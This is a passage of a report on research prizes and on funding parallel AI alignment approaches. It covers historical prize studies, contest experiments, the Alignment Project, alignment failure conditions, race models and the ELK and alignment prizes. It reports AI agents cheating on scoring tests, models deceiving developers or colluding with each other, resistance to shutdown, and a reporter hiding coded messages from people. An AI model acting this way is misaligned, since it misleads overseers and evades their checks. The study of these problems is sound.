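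The Society refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable therefore usually patented it, while those with minor inventions applied for prizes. When Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, for instance, the Society gave a gold medal to someone else for a small improvement on it. Khan found that important discoveries were less likely to follow in the fields where the Society gave prizes. The Society eventually stopped offering inducement prizes and campaigned for stronger patents.

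Khan found similar problems in France. By 1820 the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had offered 184,000 francs in prizes and had paid out 41.6 percent of that. Sometimes nobody entered, and sometimes another inventor had already solved the problem. Khan also found that Daguerre had no French patent for the government to buy in 1839, contrary to the usual account. The government gave him a pension for revealing his secret photographic process, and he had an agent patent it in England.

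Judging was another weakness of prizes. Fewer than 40 percent of the great British inventors in one of Khan's samples received any award. Inventors with an elite education were twice as likely to get one, while technical training made no significant difference. Among about 20,000 entries Khan collected from industrial fairs in American cities, those from wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. Judges at the fairs sometimes rewarded neatness or an inventor's success in overcoming hardship.

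Khan could explain very little of the variation in who won, and concludes that the awards were fairly random. But old catalogues don't record how well each machine worked, so much of the variation would have looked random even if judges had rewarded the best machines. Wealthy exhibitors may also have had better workshops, so their success may not reflect bias. The evidence for bias is more convincing for elite education, which has no obvious connection with the quality of an invention.

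Khan's findings and those of Brunt and colleagues probably conflict partly because the prizes differed. The agricultural society accepted patented inventions and tested them in the field, whereas the Royal Society of Arts rejected them and relied on committees to judge entries. Wright's theory compares prizes and patents as alternatives, but an inventor could use an agricultural medal to sell a patented machine, so good inventors did not have to choose between them.

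Khan and Brunt and colleagues also disagree about the agricultural prizes. Khan cites Samuel Sidney, who studied prizes for ten years in the nineteenth century and thought they mostly encouraged machines that were "no better than toys". Brunt and colleagues found that 63 percent of the inventions on a later economist's list of important farm machinery were among the Society's entries. This is hard to reconcile with Sidney's judgement, although it doesn't show that the prizes caused the inventions.

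In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) study recognition prizes at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London and argue that awards without cash can encourage later inventions by publicising promising technologies. Khan warns that exhibitions are a poor sample of what inventors were doing. Britain and its colonies supplied 53 percent of exhibitors in London but only 15 percent in Paris in 1855, when France supplied half. This sampling bias seriously weakens comparisons between countries but matters less for comparisons between technologies at the same exhibition. Even there, judges might have favoured technologies that were about to improve anyway.

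### How many rivals to admit

Modern software contests provide much better data, because many people attempt the same problem and a computer scores their answers. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and they competed for prizes mainly within their room. People in different rooms therefore worked on the same problem with different numbers of rivals. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random.

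Adding rivals lowered scores throughout the room, presumably because each person had less chance of winning and so made less effort. But each added rival might also produce an exceptionally good answer, so a sponsor who needs only the best answer has to weigh these two effects.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 200 points, and that going from 10 contestants to 20 lowers the average to 185. On a routine problem, most people get similar scores, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the expected best score falls from about 231 to 222. On a problem where nobody knows which method will work, the standard deviation might be 100. The expected best score then rises from about 354 to 372, even though the typical contestant does worse.

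Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on several fields, such as network mathematics and text processing. They found that more rivals improved the best score on the most uncertain problems but not on routine ones. Rivals also discouraged participants less on uncertain problems. Taylor's advice to limit entry therefore seems sound for routine work but risky when a sponsor doesn't know which approach is best.

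A sponsor may also find it hard to guess who should enter. Boudreau and colleagues cite research that found that people on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems, were more likely to succeed on problems further from their own field.

Competition can also change what people try. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied commercial logo design contests and measured originality from the content of the designs. As competition increased, designers became more likely to try something new instead of adjusting their earlier work, but when competition was very heavy, they stopped trying. Both studies suggest that rivals can discourage effort and still lead to better or more original work. Neither gives a number of rivals that a sponsor in another field could copy, and TopCoder's rooms never had more than 20 people.

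### One prize or several

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports an experiment in which 184 people in Mexico had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to medical equipment. Some worked alone and others in teams, which made 132 possible entries. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned half of them to compete for a single prize of $15,000 and the other half to compete for ten prizes, ranging from $6,000 for first place to $600 for fifth to tenth. Six industry experts scored the submissions.

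| Result | One prize | Ten prizes | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.74 | 2.43 | 23% |
| Average rank for novelty (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |

The single prize led to more novel work without reducing the number of submissions. This may be because a contestant with an ordinary idea can hope for fifth place but not first. Only about 20 of the 66 entries competing for ten prizes led to a submission, so about half of the submissions won a prize. Contestants in both groups said they would prefer several prizes, so sponsors shouldn't rely on contestants' preferences when deciding how to divide the money.

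The experiment was small, with only 42 entries leading to a submission, and the single prize showed no advantage in the judges' scores for the other qualities, such as how well the software worked. The novelty result is less likely to be a fluke of testing many outcomes, because Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected it in advance. Teams were also more likely to submit something when there was a single prize, but with just 39 teams the difference could easily be due to chance.

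In Freeman and Gelber's maze experiment, several prizes worked better than one, which seems to conflict with the Mexican experiment. But solving mazes mostly requires effort, and nobody gets extra credit for an unusual solution. Several prizes may keep weaker contestants working, while a single large prize may encourage people to take risks. A sponsor who wants a few original ideas should probably give more weight to the Mexican experiment, even though it was small.

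### Whether contestants should see each other's work

Prize entrants usually keep their work secret, but open-source developers publish unfinished work and improve each other's code. *Innovation Experiments* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a two-week contest with $6,000 in prizes that compared these arrangements on a real problem in genomics.

A total of 722 people signed up. Boudreau and Lakhani put some in a group whose members could see each other's solutions during the contest and the same number in a group whose members couldn't. A third group worked in secret at first and then switched to sharing. All the groups had the same problem and incentives, so the main difference was whether and when people could learn from each other.

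When solutions were open to all contestants, fewer people took part and those who did worked less. Economists would expect this, because a rival could copy a good idea and win with it. Yet the open group's solutions were better, both on average and overall. Contestants could see which methods worked and improve them instead of spending time on worse ones. They also explored fewer methods.

Sharing could be a mistake on a problem with many peaks, as in Sommer and Loch's landscape model, because people who copy the best current design all end up on the same peak. Boudreau and Lakhani expect separate searches to work better on such problems. The genomics problem may have suited sharing because people quickly found methods that worked well.

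In the genomics contest, people could see solutions that already worked, whereas in the model by Halac and colleagues, secrecy helps because teams give up after hearing of their rivals' failures. A sponsor might therefore have reason to share partial successes and still worry about how teams will react to news of failure.

The number of participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People in the open group learned from each other, so one early discovery could have improved the whole group's results, and the comparison might have looked different if someone in the other group had made that discovery. To find out how often sharing helps, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many separate groups.

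TopCoder later introduced a compromise in which contestants first work alone and then borrow from each other's code. This keeps some variety at the start, when people know least about which methods will work.

### The effect of choosing to compete

Boudreau and Lakhani ran another experiment to see how much it matters that people who enter a contest have chosen to do so. Over 1,000 programmers spent ten days on NASA's problem of choosing what to put in a spacecraft's medical kit, given limits on weight and space. The researchers paired people of similar skill and asked one person in each pair whether they would rather compete alone or work in a team. They then gave both people the arrangement that person preferred, whatever the other wanted.

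People who had chosen to compete alone worked for 14.9 hours on average, compared with 6.6 hours for their partners. In teams, the averages were 11.6 and 9.0 hours. For people competing alone, getting their choice mattered about as much as the chance to win a $1,000 prize.

An open contest may therefore get good results partly because it attracts people who like competing. A funder that made its existing grantees compete might see much less effort. A contest may also put off good researchers who would rather work in a team.

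### From short contests to long research programs

Most of these experiments compared different rules within a contest. They can help a sponsor design a prize, but they don't show whether a prize is better than a grant or no funding at all. The agricultural study comes closer, because it compares years when the Society offered different amounts of prize money and numbers of medals.

The genomics contest produced 30 solutions that were better than existing ones from Harvard and the US National Institutes of Health. Contestants used 89 different methods, compared with six in the published literature. Boudreau and Lakhani report that their laboratory ran 15 such challenges in areas including life sciences and space science, and that 13 matched or beat the best existing results. A challenge typically cost $25,000 to $100,000, including staff time. They estimate that a conventional project would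 have needed at least a postdoctoral researcher and a senior scientist for several months.

These comparisons favour the contests because the partners chose computing problems that outsiders could attempt, and contestants had an existing result to beat. Nobody gave a second research team the same instructions and budget at the same time. The costs also leave out the unpaid work of people who didn't win, which could be substantial when 122 people submit solutions.

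A programmer who loses a 75-minute TopCoder contest has given up little more than an evening, while DARPA's teams needed months of work and outside sponsors. In a long contest, another strong rival might prevent a team from raising money, which could discourage it far more than a rival discourages a TopCoder programmer. But people in a long contest also have time to learn new skills and find partners, so rivals might lead to more improvement than they can in 75 minutes. The short experiments can't show which effect is larger.

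The value of admitting many contestants also depends on how the sponsor scores them. TopCoder ran each program on hundreds of test cases, so an unusually high score nearly always meant an unusually good program. With a poorer test, extra contestants would also give bad entries more chances to win. The Mexican experiment used expert judges, who assessed how new and useful the software looked, not how well it worked in clinics over several years.

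Longer experiments would be possible but expensive. A sponsor could run 20 two-week contests in less than a year and assign different rules to them at random. Doing the same with five-year research prizes would require 20 problems of similar difficulty and enough money to offer a serious prize for each.

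## Whether funding rival alignment approaches raises the chance of success

Nobody has randomly assigned some funders to back one alignment approach and others to back several, so there is no direct measurement of how much a parallel strategy helps. A funder has to work out how the approaches might fail, whether they would fail together, and whether AI developers would use one that worked.

### The Alignment Project

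The Alignment Project is probably the clearest example of a parallel strategy in AI alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. By then, other governments, companies and charities had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

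The projects differ a good deal. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives and memory affect an AI system's behaviour. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that should give more predictable results.

The institute shortlisted applications based on their relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and on the team's ability. None of these criteria covers whether a project would fail for the same reason as the other projects, although reviewers may have considered it.

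The fund may not get a second round. In February 2026 the UK government announced that one would open that summer, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications then, according to its page *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute had posted a notice on its website *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Without further rounds, the most promising projects will need another funder to continue.

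The project is large for its field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for that year covers a much wider range of work.

### Seven approaches and how they could fail

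Dung and Mai examined seven approaches to see which of them might fail under the same conditions. Three of the seven adjust a model after its main training:

- **Human feedback** rewards the model for answers that people prefer.
- **AI feedback** has another AI system judge the answers against written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.

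The other four are more varied:

- **Debate** trains two systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner. It works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to do. Developers then train a new system to match what the person and the systems achieved together, and repeat the process.
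- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- **Scientist AI** is the system that LawZero is building.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which alignment approaches might fail. Developers may reject an approach because of its drawbacks, such as a less capable product. AI systems may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to behave well only so that people will deploy it. AI systems that check each other may collude. Training a model to do something narrow, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave in unrelated ways, a problem called emergent misalignment. Judging work may be about as hard as doing it. A model that behaves well in training may behave dangerously in new situations.

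| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail | May fail |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear* | Holds |
| Early deception | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds | Holds* |
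| Collusion | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear | Holds* |
| Emergent misalignment | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Judging is as hard as doing | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Dangerous behaviour in new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |

*Dung and Mai's explanation of this entry suggests that the approach may fail.

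Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all build on today's usual training process and share five of the seven weaknesses. On these ratings, adding the other two would not protect a developer who already uses human feedback against any further failure condition. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but have much larger practical drawbacks. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs people to split up every task.

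Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text in places. In the table, neither deception nor collusion is a weakness of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that systems working on different parts of a task may deceive or collude. If the text is right, the approach may fail under four conditions instead of two. This matters because they recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the approaches with the fewest weaknesses. Even in the table, representation engineering has no more weaknesses than iterated amplification, and it is much cheaper.

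These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. "May fail" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so it could be 2 percent or 90 percent. The seven conditions aren't equally likely, so the number of weaknesses is only a rough guide to how safe an approach is.

It is more useful to ask which approaches cover each other's weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition under which both fail in the table. But two conditions in the table can occur together. If models deceive people early in training and also collude, the deception may defeat representation engineering while the collusion defeats debate. A model that deceives its developers might well collude with other models too.

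### Using several approaches together

An AI developer can apply several alignment approaches to the same system, whereas the air force in Nelson's example needed only one good fighter design. If one approach fails, another may still prevent harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear power plant, for example, has reliable equipment, monitoring in case the equipment fails, and emergency plans in case the monitoring fails.

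Dung and Mai calculate that if ten approaches each have a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 percent. Even partial overlap in the causes of failure greatly raises the risk. With two approaches, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if they are independent, but 5.3 percent if half of each one's risk comes from a shared cause.

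Defence in depth, where a developer uses several approaches together, is in one respect less demanding than choosing a winner. People are safe as long as at least one approach works each time, even if nobody knows which.

It is more demanding in other respects, because the developer has to pay for every approach it uses and the approaches have to be compatible, as the Manhattan Project's linked uranium plants were. Dung and Mai think representation engineering and the three approaches based on today's training would be easy to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design, so adding them to current models would take more research.

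Approaches can also interfere with each other. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that fixing one kind of bad behaviour can make another worse. For example, training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has.

A developer can also keep an approach in reserve. Dung and Mai mention a proposed kind of system that would not resist shutdown. Developers have little reason to switch to it now, but they would want it ready if ordinary training started producing systems that strongly resist shutdown. A funder may therefore have good reason to support an approach that no company currently wants to use.

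### Finding a method and getting every developer to use it

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes group efforts whose outcome depends on the best contribution from those whose outcome depends on the worst. If several laboratories look for a cure, patients need only one of them to find it, so the search is a best-shot case. If several farmers each maintain part of a flood wall, the lowest part determines whether they all stay dry, so the wall is a weakest-link case.

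Finding an alignment method is mostly a best-shot problem, because one success may be enough if the researchers publish it and it works on other companies' systems. But developers also have to use the method, which is closer to a weakest-link problem because a single developer who doesn't use it could release a dangerous system.

Suppose researchers have a 60 percent chance of finding a good method, and five leading developers each have a 90 percent chance of using it properly. If success requires all five to use it properly and their decisions are independent, the chance that they all do is 59 percent, so the overall chance of success is 35 percent. Funding more approaches might raise the chance of finding a method to 80 percent and the overall chance to 47 percent. Raising each developer's chance of using the method properly to 98 percent would do more, bringing the overall chance to 54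 percent without any extra research.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributors provide much too little of a best-shot good, presumably because each can hope that someone else will succeed. This is a reason for governments and charities to pay for alignment research. He found a smaller shortfall for weakest-link goods, where anyone who does less lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. AI developers may be less cooperative than that suggests, because a company that skips an expensive safety measure might overtake its rivals.

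It is also unclear how many developers matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few were close to building the most capable systems, but more developers may be able to do so as costs fall. But one careless developer might do limited harm if everyone else has well-aligned systems that can help contain it.

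### Whether most approaches miss the hard part

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that most alignment research avoids the central difficulty. He expects that AI systems will at some point become much more capable in many fields at once, and that the good behaviour they learned in training will not carry over. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but humans invented birth control once they were clever enough.

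Soares asked whether each of over a dozen plans would help with this problem. He thought that training systems to be truthful would not help, because nobody knows how to make any goal survive such a jump. In his view, splitting work among many limited AI systems would avoid the problem only if limited systems were powerful enough to be useful. He had more hope for John Wentworth's research on whether different minds naturally form the same concepts, because its success would make it easier to give a goal to a system that thinks very differently from people. Soares wrote most of his assessments as imaginary conversations and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans.

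His complaint is about which approaches researchers choose. He wrote that if about a hundred fairly uncorrelated approaches were aimed at the hard part, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each one. This is mathematically sound, since a hundred independent approaches would have about an even chance of producing at least one success if each had only a 0.7 percent chance of working.

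Soares also described a reply that he associated with the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, though he admitted that his version was something of a caricature. According to this reply, human evolution involved no attempt to make people care about having as many descendants as possible, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals during training and correct them, so a little ingenuity might be enough. Soares did not expect much more warning before the jump, so the rapid progress of AI since 2022 hasn't settled this disagreement, and his prediction is difficult to test in advance.

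A funder who is unsure can treat a jump in capability as a possible shared cause of failure and make sure some of the approaches it funds would still work after one. Experts disagree about which approaches would. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on systems of any capability. Soares supports research on understanding models' internal workings, but he doubts the tools would still work on a system that had developed unfamiliar concepts.

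### Choosing without a trusted test

Even if one of the approaches worked, people might not be able to tell. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose bad judgments, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

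Ten studies that all suggest a system is safe may look convincing, but they could all be wrong together if they depend on the same theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing resources among research projects as a task that people judge badly. So a funder may wrongly think it is supporting a wide range of approaches.

The lack of a test is less of a problem for defence in depth than for a funder looking for a single winner. But someone still has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and they will have to rely on the same indirect evidence.

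This is a good reason to spend part of the money on better tests, which would make all the other research more useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts could use a proposed method to check an AI system's work, and experts could then judge whether their conclusions were right. Such experiments can't prove that a method would work on a system more capable than any expert, but they could rule out methods that fail even on easier questions.

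### Developers who race

Developers may also neglect a good method because they are afraid of falling behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of this problem that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A disaster then happens with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

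A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures how much teams mind losing. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. The second team will do this if s − d is more than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff if the leader wins. The highest safety at which the leader can stay ahead is therefore d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

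With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the lead is likely to be smaller. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

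This is a reason to worry about more AI developers, but not about more alignment researchers, who aren't trying to build the system first. For a funder, how much an approach slows developers down matters as well as how well it works. If research halved the speed that teams had to give up for safety, the leader in the first example could choose 0.6 instead of 0.3 and still win.

The model is very simple, but people in an experiment behaved somewhat similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a simplified race game, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how often companies would do the same, because they also face laws, customers and employees who may object.

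*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms may race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Firms find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their capabilities. If the model is right, research that reveals a serious danger could help even if it offers no solution, because it would give developers a reason to slow down.

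### Research that also speeds up AI

Developers readily adopt alignment approaches that also improve their products. Training on human feedback became standard partly because it made erratic models follow instructions. But such research may also bring dangerous systems closer. Soares complained that some supposed alignment research was really work on making AI more capable, and feared that others would use even interpretability research that way. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises a similar concern about building AI assistants for alignment researchers, because OpenAI could use the same assistants to speed up its other work.

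A funder can't solve this problem just by avoiding commercially useful research, because developers in a race may refuse to adopt an approach that only costs them money. It should instead consider what would happen without its grant. A company would probably pay for profitable research anyway, so a grant for it may make little difference to safety or speed. Governments and charities can probably achieve more by supporting approaches that companies neglect and making them cheaper to use. Dung and Mai likewise think publicly funded programs are better placed than companies to develop Scientist AI.

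### Whether there are enough researchers

More money may just move the same few researchers from one approach to another. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, repeated an estimate that only 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Dividing 300 people among 60 approaches would leave five for each, and some approaches may need a larger team to have any real chance. A funder might do better with ten well-staffed approaches that differ in important ways.

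The field has grown since then, and the response to the Alignment Project suggests that many more people would like to join it. The project also funded mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, not all of whom need to come from existing alignment teams. But it accepted about one application in 13, and the published figures don't show how many of the rejected ones were good enough to fund. New researchers also need experienced advisers, who are harder to find quickly.

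### AI agents as parallel researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than the weak one, to 1, if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

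The agents improved faster and finished with a higher score when the researchers gave each of them a different approach to start with. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon settled on a few kinds of method, much like Kitcher's chemists. But Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine under each arrangement, so, as in the genomics contest, one lucky discovery could have decided the comparison.

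Chen and colleagues found much less benefit from variety. They assigned five agents, running the newer Claude Opus 4.8, to each of ten known alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents shared their results and mostly converged on one kind of training method for each failure. For example, 95 percent of their methods for reducing power-seeking trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't get better scores, and giving five agents five different ideas from human researchers didn't help either.

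In two further trials, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more unusual methods. These methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the tests whose scores the agents were trying to raise. In a separate check of behaviour in conversation, models showed much less power-seeking with the unusual method but were more prone to telling users what they wanted to hear.

The two studies probably got different results on variety because their problems were different. Researchers had already published good methods for many of the failures Chen and colleagues chose, and the agents read this work before they started. Wen and colleagues chose a more open problem, and variety should help more when nobody knows what kind of method will work. Aligning systems more capable than people is more like Wen and colleagues' problem, so a funder should probably make sure agents working on it try different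 approaches.

Agents also make failed attempts much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour to run each agent, not counting the computers used for training. In an earlier version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those researchers worked on. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

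These low costs are most useful when there is a good test, and even then the agents may exploit its flaws. Some agents in the first study worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted this or several other ways the agents cheated. One of the best methods made no clear difference when they tried it in Anthropic's own training system. Chen and colleagues used stricter rules and found cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts.

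Running more agents may also add less variety than hiring more people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies of the same model may make the same mistakes because they share training. Using models from several companies might help, although they have probably learned from much of the same text. Having agents work in teams may create another problem, since a study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

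Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-defined problems and leave people more time for vague ones that need human judgment. A funder could pay for agents to try many methods on problems that have a reliable test, and for people to study problems that lack one. If it paid only for work that agents could score, it would get many attempts at problems that researchers already know how to measure.

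## Which alignment problems suit prizes

Prizes need a good selection test even more than grants do, because the sponsor has to decide in advance what it will pay for. Many of the hardest problems in AI alignment have no such test, but sponsors have offered prizes for alignment research since 2017. The sums have been small compared with the £27 million for the Alignment Project's grants.

### The AI Alignment Prize

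In late 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev started a contest for good new work on alignment, funded by the researcher Paul Christiano. They set no specific problem, so it was close to a recognition prize. In *From Announcement*, the three explain that the first round went so well that they paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. The table uses figures from LessWrong's *2017 2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

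| Round | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The simple model of entry described earlier fits these figures badly. Average winnings rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters, so money was probably not the main attraction. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), Slepnev suggested that the novelty had worn off and that nobody does good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was a stronger motive, but it shrank as fewer people entered. One entrant was discouraged because the winning work looked more polished than anything a beginner could produce.

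Several people in the same discussion thought the winners would have done their work anyway. Vanessa Kosoy is a partial exception. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Kosoy's essay on using learning theory for alignment the top award in the third round, and Kosoy said that without the prize the essay would probably not have existed, or would have appeared much later. Another commenter thought a year was too short a trial, since researchers may need to see that a prize will continue before they spend six months on an idea in the hope of winning.

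Some of the winning ideas lasted. In the fourth round, Alexander Turner won with a method that penalises an AI system for changing how well it could achieve other goals, and later papers tested it in simulated worlds. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won with *Embedded Agency*, a widely read account of the problems facing a system that is part of the world it reasons about. Neither idea has become a standard way to train commercial models. All three winners were already working on alignment, so little of their later work can be credited to the prize.

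### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it. To predict that image correctly, the system must contain information about the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report that information.

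The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. An honest one translates the model's information into answers people understand. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

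The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, studies the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it would fail. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder, with prizes that didn't require solving the whole problem. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), a proposal could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published. A promising idea that was new to ARC, or that took a new idea to break, could win up to $50,000.

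The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. Entering took little time. One person spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 if their author had been eligible.

Most of the proposals explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how similar they would be. Its *ELK prize results* explains how the main groups of proposals fail. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system. The reporter could help that system through a code hidden in its wording, without telling people the truth. Others suggested starting with a simple model, for which honest reporting may be easiest, and gradually making it more powerful. This could fail if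 the model acquires an entirely new way of representing the world. Training several reporters and requiring them to agree doesn't help if they all imitate human beliefs.

Many of these counterexamples assume that predicting what people will believe is much simpler than translating what the model represents. If that is true, a large share of the entries fail for the same reason. The 197 proposals were therefore much less varied than one would expect from so many entries, which suggests that an open contest won't automatically produce independent approaches.

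ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Entrants could tolerate this when prizes were a few thousand dollars, but judging a $1 million prize the same way would probably lead to disputes.

A major purpose of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest on latent knowledge was to teach people how ARC thinks about the problem, and it seems to have done that well. It was less useful as a source of solutions. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC's own work moved on to a different question, how to estimate what a system will do by treating its parts as unrelated unless there is evidence of a connection. ARC called this question central to its approach to latent knowledge.

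### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000, and $150,000 in other prizes, for important tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers hoped such tasks would reveal where training teaches models behaviour that could become dangerous.

The contest ran from June to October 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 awards, all third prizes of $5,000, so the organisers paid out about a fifth of the prize money. They could test each entry's central claim by running its task on models of different sizes, including some that entrants could not use. They still had to judge how important and surprising each task was.

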